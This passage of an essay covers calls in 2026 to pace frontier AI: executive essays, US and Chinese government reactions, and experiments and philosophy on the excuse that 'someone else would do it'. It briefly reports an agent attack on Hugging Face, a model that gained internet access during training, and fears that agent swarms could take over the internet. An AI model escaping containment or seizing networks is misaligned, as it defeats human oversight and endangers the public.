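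A Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay, published by Huxiu under a title that means roughly "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", makes two objections. One is that if someone argues both that his own company must be fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first argument will have any effect. This is a little unfair, because in a stag hunt a company can sensibly race while others race and still want everybody to stop, and Pachocki had said that OpenAI would hold back alone if necessary.

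The other objection is that calling AI "grown" shifts responsibility away from the people who choose the data and the training objective and decide when to switch the computers on. This objection is right, and it applies equally to Amodei's remark that AI almost emerges spontaneously. Engineers may be unable to predict what a training run will produce, but someone still has to order the chips and start the run.

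### What Amodei changed his mind about

On 12 September Amodei published a new essay. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
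2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

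Both are reasons why slowing down has become more desirable, but they don't make it more feasible, and he had said in January that it wasn't feasible. If competition had made a substantial slowdown impossible, greater danger would only have made the situation worse. He must either have overstated the obstacles in January or have come to think that fear would remove some of them.

The slowdown Amodei wants is also limited. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that progress will still seem fast. Companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks an agreement with China to ban narrow uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to reach. Joint standards for testing models would be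 harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI harder still. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to "only somewhat fast".

He also says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little by studying them. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument about timing than anything in his January essay, because here he says what people would do with the delay.

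Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". By Raschka's measure, that lead was only two to three months in late 2026, though it would last longer if Chinese developers depend on American models and would therefore slow down too. Otherwise, slowing down by a year or more without losing the lead would require much tighter chip controls or an agreement with China.

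In the sequel, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing frontier development. But he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

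The benefits of AI and the possibility of making it safe might make a pause undesirable, but not infeasible. The fear of authoritarian states is closer to a practical obstacle, but it applies only to a pause by the democracies alone, and China could join a coordinated one. He had said at Davos in January that he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined, so his real disagreement with people who want one may be about whether China would ever agree.

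Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". This is hard to reconcile with the replaceability claim. If others would build AI nearly as fast, stopping would make as little difference then as it would now. A company that would stop anyway is not building merely because others would take its place. Its justification depends on the belief that it can make AI safe, and its rivals' behaviour is no evidence that it can.

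Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

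Lifland's plan would at least test whether China is willing to stop, which nobody did with the Soviet Union in 1950. But the test would use up some of the lead over China before anyone knew the result. Because that lead is short, the negotiators would have to find out quickly whether China was bargaining or just catching up.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

Other company leaders endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, though the details needed work. Altman later said that AI would still progress rapidly, but "slower than it otherwise could". According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI said it would support international methods for deciding when development should "slow or stop",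 while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

The agreement is evidence that companies can want restraint even when they face competition, but saying so was easy. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was only an attempt to get favourable regulation or to influence the coming election.

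US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already rejected a pause on 8 September, two days after Pachocki's essay and four days before Amodei's. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He had been making the same case since at least June, when *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) covered his speech in New York.

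President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and, in a post reported in CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026), called the campaign against AI a conspiracy. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026). Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

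Bessent claimed only that the United States could not stop developing AI while China carried on, which leaves open what it should do if China were willing to stop. His reasoning resembles Truman's question about whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, except that Bessent made a claim about China's intentions as well as its abilities. If losing to China is so bad that nothing else matters, no risk of losing control of AI could justify slowing down. But that premise is a value judgement, and many people who share his fear of China would reject it.

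Chinese officials objected mainly that Amodei wanted China to join in pacing AI while the United States continued to deny it advanced chips. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricted the computing power China needed to work on frontier models.

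The Huxiu commentator takes a harder line, arguing that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international standards and audits would write the leaders' current position into law. The Americans, including Bessent, have the opposite fear, that a slowdown would cost them their lead. A deal would have to address both fears, perhaps by letting the country that is behind catch up to an agreed level. That would be hard to sell in Washington, because Amodei and Bessent both insist on staying ahead.

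China might still accept an offer it found fair. President Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security has written that the country should speed up work on managing AI's security risks. Like the American executives' tweets, such statements are easy to make and don't commit anyone to act. But they show that Bessent was not simply reporting what China had said when he made his forecast.

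### Two pauses, an accord and a hotline

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. In November, OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* and said that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

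OpenAI made these pauses during a close race, without any promise from its rivals to stop. The pauses disprove the extreme view that competition never allows a company to stop, and they partly answer Sacks's dare. But OpenAI was repairing particular failures and expected to resume within days. A two-week pause is also shorter than most of the measured gaps between developers, so the company risked much less than it would by stopping for a year.

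The less demanding parts of Amodei's plan had more success. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and OpenAI had promised to do the same. The White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Trump had called the demand for a slowdown a conspiracy, so his government's support for outside evaluators is a notable shift. However, evaluators check how carefully a company works, and they slow it down only if someone has agreed to act on what they find.

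When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September, they agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. In November Bessent announced a wider dialogue on superintelligence, which was to advance at a meeting in Shenzhen that month. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

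These arrangements came only two months after Bessent's "the Chinese won't pause," so relations between the two governments were less fixed than he had made them sound. But a hotline doesn't commit either side to a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in June 1963, and it limited no weapons, although the two governments signed the partial test ban treaty less than two months later. In the race models of Fudenberg and Koh, the outcome depends on how soon each side learns that the other has stopped. A channel for reporting accidents doesn't provide that information, though it might help officials build the trust they would need to exchange it.

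### Binding rules in December 2026

The agreements of 2026 were mostly voluntary. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) found that Congress was divided and inactive on AI in mid-September, and thought it was unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal. At the end of November, Amodei was still offering only "an early outline" of a possible federal law.

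Some governments have set binding rules for AI companies. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Amodei notes that neither applies to companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In China, companies must register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them.

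These laws require companies to disclose information and take precautions, which may slow them a little. None of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. Legislators have therefore not yet tested whether a binding limit would work, so the lack of one doesn't show that it is impossible. But anyone who expects a long slowdown soon is relying on governments to impose a limit they have so far declined to impose.

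### Inevitability as a sales pitch

Critics have long suspected that technology companies call their products inevitable because it is good for business. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), named this attitude "inevitabilism". She interviewed data scientists and engineers about the "internet of things", the plan to connect household objects and almost everything else to the internet. Many told her that the talk of inevitability hid economic motives, since customers weren't asking for these products but companies needed somewhere to grow. Zuboff argued that such talk hides the people who profit from a technology and leaves everyone else feeling helpless.

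Her evidence is persuasive because it came from insiders who doubted the pitch. The case of AI is less clear, because hundreds of millions of people do choose to use it and many of its builders sincerely believe that it is coming whatever they do. But their sincerity doesn't settle whether they are responsible for building it. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, objects that describing AI as something that happens to people lets those who design and deploy it avoid accountability. The political theorist Jodi Dean also regards the claim that AI is inevitable as part of how companies sell it.

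In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies the criticism to Amodei. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", he writes, because new technologies go where the money is and regulation changes where that is. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has told investors of a potential $30 trillion market. He doesn't think such a company should decide how fast the industry goes. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as a "positioning statement" as well as a warning.

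Companies' spending is better evidence of what they believe than their motives are. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, warned in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In 2025 investors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million into a political fund to oppose strict regulation of AI, and the fund chose Bores as its first target. The donors may believe that AI will arrive eventually, but spending that much suggests they think laws could change when it arrives or who profits from it.

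The reply to all these critics is that a company may gain from the belief that rivals are close behind and still be right about it. Critics also accused the same executives of self-interest when they changed their message. In January, Amodei's claim that nobody could slow AI suited a company that wanted to keep building. In September, Sacks thought that calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulation that would protect the leading companies, and Global Times saw them as a plan to hold back China. If self-interest can explain both messages, pointing to it doesn't help anyone judge which one is true.

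Knowing who benefits from a claim can help people decide whether to take it on trust. This hardly matters for claims about how quickly competitors match a new model, because anyone can check them against measurements that independent groups publish. A company's assurances that its models are safe enough for work to continue, or that it would stop if they weren't, are much harder to check. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the people who would lose money by stopping, at least until evaluators inside the companies can publish their findings.

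## Experiments and surveys on what the belief does to people

When company leaders say that AI is coming whatever anyone does, they may change how their listeners behave, whether or not the claim is true. Economists have tested a small version of this effect by offering people money to cause harm and varying whether somebody else could cause the same harm if the first person refuses.

### Mice, money and markets

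Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, gave people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. Participants knew the mouse was healthy and watched a video of mice dying in gas. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money.

Other participants bargained over €20 in pairs. If the buyer and seller agreed on a split, a mouse died; otherwise it lived. Over ten rounds, 72.2% of the 36 sellers were willing at least once to trade for €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the share was 75.9%, and prices fell sharply.

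In the university's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk linked behaviour in large markets to the saying "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." But this excuse can't explain the trading in pairs, where either person could save the mouse by refusing and nobody could replace them. The share willing to trade in pairs was nearly as high as in the larger market.

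Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that Falk and Szech had compared people who decided once with people who traded ten times. Their own experiment in Zurich had people decide or trade, either once or ten times. Participants could take up to 20 francs, or leave it and have the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table gives the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

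| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made almost no difference in one round, and the gap over ten rounds could easily be chance. Repetition made a large difference, partly because anyone who gave in at least once in ten rounds counted as willing. If each person's median price is used instead, about 57% count as willing with or without bargaining.

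Economists still disagree about whether markets erode morals. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that Falk and Szech's results support the opposite conclusion. But Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, gave traders and people deciding alone the same number of rounds and still found a difference. Over four rounds, 89% of the traders gave up a charity donation at least once for a payment no larger than the donation, compared with 59% of those deciding alone. None of these comparisons isolates the belief that someone else would cause the harm anyway.

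### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) put 128 students into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each student privately chose whether to take €10, and if even one student took the money, all eight mice died. A refusal could therefore save the mice only if the other seven students refused too.

In these groups 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of students who decided alone about a single mouse. The difference was only just statistically significant. Every mouse in all 16 groups died. The 124 students who decided alone appear to be the same people as in the 2013 experiment, so the two mouse results are not fully independent.

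A little algebra explains why a student who cares about mice might still take the money. Let *p* be the probability that all seven others refuse, and let *c* be how bad the student would feel about the deaths, measured in units of €10. Taking the money is worth 1 − *c*. Refusing is worth −(1 − *p*)*c* on average, because the mice die anyway unless everyone else refuses. Taking the money is therefore better if

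*c* < 1/*p*

A student who is certain to be decisive takes the money only if the deaths feel less bad than losing €10. With a 10% chance of being decisive, the student takes it unless the deaths feel worse than losing €100.

Falk and colleagues asked the students who were in groups how likely they thought it was that all the others had refused the money. Those who gave a higher chance were much less likely to take the money themselves (the correlation was −0.54). Among those who were sure they could make no difference, 17.9% refused anyway.

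Most students greatly overestimated their influence. If the other seven had behaved like the students who decided alone, the chance that all seven would refuse would have been 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%. Because people took the money more often in groups, the chance was actually about 0.2%. Yet a quarter of the students estimated it at more than 35%. One reason may be that people are bad at multiplying probabilities. Even a student who thought each of the others was 80% likely to refuse should have estimated only a 21% chance that all seven would.

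The drop from 1.3% to 0.2% is a small example of a self-fulfilling belief. Students took the money partly because they expected others to, and each student who took it made everyone else's refusal less likely to matter.

The students gave their estimates just after deciding, so those who took the money might have exaggerated other people's selfishness to excuse themselves. Falk and colleagues checked this in a second experiment, in which participants chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. They asked 87 outsiders to guess how the groups would behave, and the outsiders' guesses were about the same as the participants'. Self-serving estimates therefore don't seem to explain the result.

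The charity experiment also confirmed the main finding with new participants. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole €120 donation. After the groups learned that their donation was lost, the experimenters unexpectedly repeated the choice. The share keeping the money rose to about 71% in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone.

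In another version, the eight people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Overall, 72.1% kept the money, but this overstates their selfishness because the first selfish choice destroyed the donation and left later people nothing to save. About 32% kept the money while the donation was intact, compared with about 95% after someone had destroyed it. Of the people who chose first, 43.3% kept the money, much like people deciding alone. In the second round, after nearly every group had lost its donation, 76.7% of those choosing first kept the money.

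The mice came from laboratories that had bred them for research, found them unsuitable and would normally have gassed them. The participants thought they were choosing whether to have a mouse killed, and learned only afterwards that they had been choosing whether to rescue one that would otherwise die. Had they known this, they would have had a much stronger excuse for taking the money, and more of them might have taken it.

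### Whether a social norm holds people back

People may refuse to do something widely condemned even when others would do it. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper by Bartling and Özdemir, reported that participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place, but only where no social norm classed the selfish act as immoral.

Bartling and Özdemir are more cautious in the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), where they write only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect.

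Ziegler and colleagues give a good reason for that caution. In their Amsterdam experiment, five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. The first trades were profitable, but the last ones gave the buyer and seller only €0.20 to share. One market limited each person to one trade and another to three, so in both, anyone who refused reduced the number of possible trades. A third market had no limit, so the other traders could make all the trades that one person refused.

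Refusing to trade reduced the total number of trades in the two markets with limits. The least profitable trades were attempted by 16% of people in the market where each person could make one trade, and by 32% where each could make three, compared with 83% in the market without limits. In these trades, people gave up €1.50 worth of vaccine for a few cents each.

Ziegler and colleagues asked participants afterwards how most people would judge such trades, and participants considered them about equally inappropriate in all three markets. The traders had therefore not come to think that their behaviour was acceptable, but far fewer people followed the norm once others could replace them. The result was just as strong when the experimenters formed groups of people with similar, middling moral views, so it was not due to a few unscrupulous traders.

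The two sets of experiments could be compatible, since a norm may restrain one identifiable person making one noticeable choice more than it restrains ten people making many tiny trades. But this evidence suggests that public disapproval may not stop people from building a dangerous technology if each builder expects someone else to take their place.

### Telling people that others will do it

People might trade more because they expect others to, or expect others to trade because they want to trade themselves. To separate these explanations, Ziegler and colleagues gave traders different information just before one of the less profitable trades. Some learned that in an earlier session an average of 8.5 out of ten traders had been active at that point. Others learned of a session in which nobody had been. Both reports were true, although the second came from a market with different rules.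 Traders who received the first report were more active, so the expectation does affect behaviour.

Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, tested arguments of this kind on a sample chosen to represent the German population. In work with Alexander Danzer, he asked people to choose between cheaper products and ones that caused less carbon dioxide. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey. Nobody travelled, but for a fifth of the participants one decision had real consequences. Those who had picked the flight could receive the €25 difference, while picking the train led to a donation that cut emissions.

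One group of participants saw only the products. A second group also read plain facts, for example that both the flight and the train would definitely run. A third group read the facts and a replacement excuse, which said that the flight would take place anyway and "someone else might take it instead". A fourth group read that the seat might otherwise stay empty.

People given either excuse were more likely to choose the product with higher emissions than people who saw only the products. The waste argument had a significantly larger effect than the plain facts, but the replacement excuse did not. Holzmann also found that the effect of the waste argument lasted one to two weeks in two of the three choices. Participants overestimated how many others chose the selfish option by 11 to 23 percentage points, but telling them the true figures did not weaken this effect.

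These results suggest that "someone else might do it" is a weaker excuse in ordinary shopping than in the laboratory markets. The wording may be part of the reason, because "might" leaves room for doubt, whereas people who defend building AI usually say "will". People also learned from the plain facts that others faced the same choice, so some may have thought of the excuse themselves.

Holzmann then tested whether people who can be replaced support rules that would bind everyone. In a simple market for a product that caused emissions, some participants were the only buyer, while others shared the market with a second buyer who could buy whatever they left. Support for a carbon price was about five points lower in the shared market if the revenue went into the state budget, even though replaceable buyers have a good reason to want one, since abstaining alone achieves little. Support did not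 fall significantly if the money went back to the participants or to environmental projects. Holzmann suspects that some people thought it unfair to shut the other buyer out. The effect is small, but it counts against assuming that people who see no point in acting alone will support regulation instead.

No published experiment seems to have compared people told that advanced AI is inevitable with people told that it isn't, to see whether they would build it, work for a company that does, or support a slowdown. The AI race experiment described earlier varied the risk, not what participants were told about inevitability. An experiment that varied that message would be easy to run, and the most important people to recruit would be engineers considering job offers.

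### Warming to what is bound to happen

A belief in inevitability could also change what people want. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this before the American presidential election of 2000. They gave 288 people, including Democrats, Republicans and people with no party, different forecasts of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win, then asked how desirable each result would be. Partisans rated the other candidate's victory as less bad when it seemed more likely, and their own candidate's victory as less good when it seemed less likely. People with no party did not adjust their views in this way. In a second study, 203 students adjusted their views of rises and cuts in tuition fees in much the same way as the partisans, if the change mattered to them.

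People's reactions to an outcome may depend heavily on whether they think it is certain or only probable. Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons reported in 2012 that people who thought a restriction on their freedom was sure to take effect viewed it more favourably than a comparison group. Those who thought there was a small chance it would not take effect viewed it less favourably than the comparison group. If this holds for technology, telling people that AI is inevitable could make them accept it, while telling them it is very likely could make them resist it.

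Laurin (2018) then looked at real changes. San Franciscans liked a ban on plastic water bottles more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. Smokers in Ontario played down how much they had lost through a new ban on smoking in certain places, and Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favorably once he had been inaugurated. People had known that these changes were coming, but much of the adjustment came only once the changes were real.

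Laurin's three comparisons were field studies without random assignment, though one followed a preregistered plan. All of these studies measured attitudes to laws, fees and presidents that the participants could do little about, and none was about a technology. An AI engineer, by contrast, can refuse to work on the outcome as well as dislike it.

### What polls ask about AI

In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. If hearing that something is inevitable made people like it, Americans might have grown fond of rapid AI progress by now. But the poll doesn't refute the psychologists, since nobody knows how Americans would feel if they had heard less about inevitability. Many may also doubt that AI is inevitable, in which case the 2012 study would lead us to expect resistance.

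AI researchers were more evenly divided when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. That was long before AI did much of the work of AI research, and their answers could be quite different today. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 wanted ways to pace such research, but signatories are not a representative sample.

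All these questions concern how fast AI should develop. Polls on whether anyone could slow it are much harder to find. The Pew Research Center came fairly close in April 2025, when it reported that 59% of American adults and 46% of AI experts said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. But someone could feel unable to avoid AI at work and still think Congress could regulate it.

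Pollsters would need to ask a question missing from these polls: whether the United States and China could slow AI if both governments decided to, rather than whether they will. The answer matters because a person who wants a slowdown but believes it is impossible has little reason to vote or campaign for one.

### From ten euros to a career

The strongest laboratory result is that people cause more harm when they expect others to cause it anyway. Experiments in Bonn and Amsterdam found this effect in decisions involving mice and two charities. But most participants were students in their early twenties who decided about a few euros, anonymously and within minutes.

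The students in Bonn gained only €10 from killing a mouse. An engineer with a job offer has far more money at stake, which makes an excuse more tempting, but also has weeks to think and friends who will ask about the decision. The engineer may also believe that the work will cure diseases. It is therefore hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller in a career decision, and no experiment has measured it there.

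People outside laboratories also reason this way. Andrew Fastow was the chief financial officer of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding enormous losses, and he served six years in prison. In an interview quoted by Falk and colleagues, he said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He said this after his conviction, when he had reason to sound sorry, so it is better evidence that the thought is familiar to executives than that it caused his crimes.

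The harm also works differently in AI development. In the groups of eight, one selfish choice killed all the mice, and further selfish choices did no more damage. But if each additional AI developer makes the others cut more corners, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, then each one adds to the risk. The excuse that one's own choice makes no difference was accurate in the experiment, but people might also use it in a case where it is false.

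The closest comparison for AI companies is the Amsterdam markets. About five firms lead AI development, which resembles the market where each trader could make up to a fifth of the trades and most people held back from the worst ones. But those traders held back because the others could not take over their share, whereas the rivals of an AI company that withdrew could hire its engineers and sell to its customers. That company would be more like a trader in the market without limits, where 83% of people went ahead.

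## Whether "someone else would do it" excuses taking part

The Amsterdam traders did more harm when others could replace them, but no experiment can show whether being replaceable made the harm they did less wrong. The best-known test case is George, a chemist whom the philosopher Bernard Williams invented for *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished his doctorate. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his small children are suffering because his wife has to support the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to someone without his scruples, who would probably advance the research faster.

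Williams thought utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good they do overall, would say George should obviously take the job. He expected many other people to wonder whether that could be right.

### The case for the excuse

The utilitarian answer looks strongest from the point of view of the people the weapons might one day kill. If George refuses, the weapons will be ready sooner and his children will stay poor. The only benefit is to George, who can feel that he had no part in making them.

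Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, defended judging such choices by their results, but he saw that "someone else would do it" could excuse almost anything. Someone else would always be willing to work as a hired killer, run a gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen or torture prisoners for the South African police. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse from these people, and Glover asked how someone who cares about results could argue against it.

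Glover rejected the popular reply "What if everyone did that?" because the answer depends on how one describes "that". If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But George is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did the same, nothing would change. Some philosophers would forbid George to include other people's behaviour in the description. Glover thought this rule could lead to disaster, since a country facing armed enemies might then disarm alone and be destroyed.

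Glover also discussed what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's statement in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admired people who live like this. But he thought that admiring their character was different from agreeing with their choices, and that other people often suffer when someone refuses to take part in wrongdoing.

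His own answer was to look for consequences that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses a weapons job might do useful research instead, while the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. Refusing on principle can influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works as slowly as possible will have to lie for years, and may become dishonest in other parts of life.

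Glover thought people especially underrated "spirals", in which each person's choice affects how many others choose the same way. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Refusals to do a certain kind of work could spread in a similar way.

He conceded that these effects don't always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting, and George nearly fits that description. Williams also thought that George's position was not public enough for his choice to set a precedent. The leading AI companies' choices are public enough, because competitors, investors and governments watch almost everything they do.

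This reasoning assumes that only outcomes matter. Williams argued that if so, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, and he called this "negative responsibility". An engineer who says that joining a company is harmless because it changes nothing must therefore also consider the good that he or she could do elsewhere.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, accepted this implication. He argued in 2014 that some people could do more good by taking well-paid but morally controversial jobs and giving away much of the money, partly because whoever replaced them would probably give less. His argument applies only to people who donate much of their pay, which few people who say "someone else would do it" do. But in 2017 he and Benjamin Todd advised that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good was a mistake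 in the vast majority of cases.

### What withdrawing is worth

A simple formula shows how much of the excuse survives if one counts only results. Let *r* be the chance that someone else builds the technology if one builder withdraws. Let *H* be the harm, minus any benefits, if that builder goes ahead. If a successor builds it instead, let *D* be the harm avoided because the technology arrives later. Withdrawing prevents all the harm with probability 1 − *r*, and prevents only *D* with probability *r*. Its expected good is therefore

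(1 − *r*)*H* + *rD*

Suppose *r* is 0.95, which is about what the Poisson formula gives for a builder with an average of three independent rivals who would succeed. If *H* is 100 and *D* is 2, the expected good is

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 5 + 1.9 = 6.9

If 100 stands for 100,000 deaths, this builder would save an average of 6,900 lives by withdrawing, even with a 95% chance of being replaced. Most of those savings come from the 5% chance that nobody else would go ahead. The average is zero only in special cases, such as when replacement is certain and the successor would be just as fast and careful.

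A successor might also be more reckless. *D* then has to include the extra harm as well as the benefit of delay, so it can be negative. If the delay prevents 2 units of harm but the successor's carelessness adds 12, *D* is −10 and withdrawing is worth 5 − 9.5 = −4.5, which means that, judged by results alone, the builder should stay.

| Chance of replacement | *D* = 2 | *D* = 0 | *D* = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
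| 50% | 51 | 50 | 45 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 5 | −4.5 |
| 99% | 2.98 | 1 | −8.9 |

At a 95% chance of replacement, the sign changes once *D* falls below about −5.3, which means the successor would do just over 5% more harm. In George's case, the older chemist is certain that the rival will take the job if George refuses, so *r* is 1 and only *D* matters. The rival is keener, so *D* is negative, and utilitarians would therefore tell George to accept.

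Real builders are never this certain, and small errors in their estimates matter. If *r* is really 0.8 instead of 0.95, withdrawing with *D* at 2 is worth 21.6 instead of 6.9. Builders who want to continue also have a motive to overestimate how soon rivals would replace them and how careless those rivals would be. They may be wrong, too, in believing that they are the careful ones.

For most engineers, *r* is so close to 1 that the first term of the formula is almost zero. What they could do in another job probably matters more.

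Sometimes withdrawing reduces the danger even though the technology is certain to arrive. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest race model, the chance of disaster falls by about 17 percentage points if one of three identical teams leaves, so *D* is about 17 when a disaster counts as 100. The benefit disappears if a new team replaces the one that left, so a company considering withdrawal needs to know whether only its existing rivals would carry on or a new competitor would join them.

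### Causing a harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose a gunman kills a man while a second gunman waits nearby, ready to shoot if the first doesn't. The victim would have died anyway, but the first gunman still killed him, and a court would convict the gunman of murder. Philosophers call this "preemption", and it shows that an act can cause a harm that would have happened without it.

A defender of the excuse can grant this and ask why causing a death matters if the victim would have been no better off otherwise. One answer is that each gunman owes it to the man not to kill him, and the second gunman's willingness to kill him doesn't release the first from that duty. If it did, two murderers could each be excused by the other's presence.

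Judges considered a real case of this kind after the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995. Dražen Erdemović was a soldier in a Bosnian Serb unit that shot about 1,200 men and boys at a farm, and he thought he had killed about 70 of them. He said he had refused at first, and that his commander told him he could line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. In 1997 the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided by three votes to two that even such a threat could not be a complete defence to killing innocent people.

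Antonio Cassese, one of the two who disagreed, thought that duress could be a defence if the victims would have died anyway, because the soldier's refusal would only have added his own death. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the soldier being threatened with immediate death as well as being replaceable, whereas an AI researcher who resigns usually gets another well-paid job.

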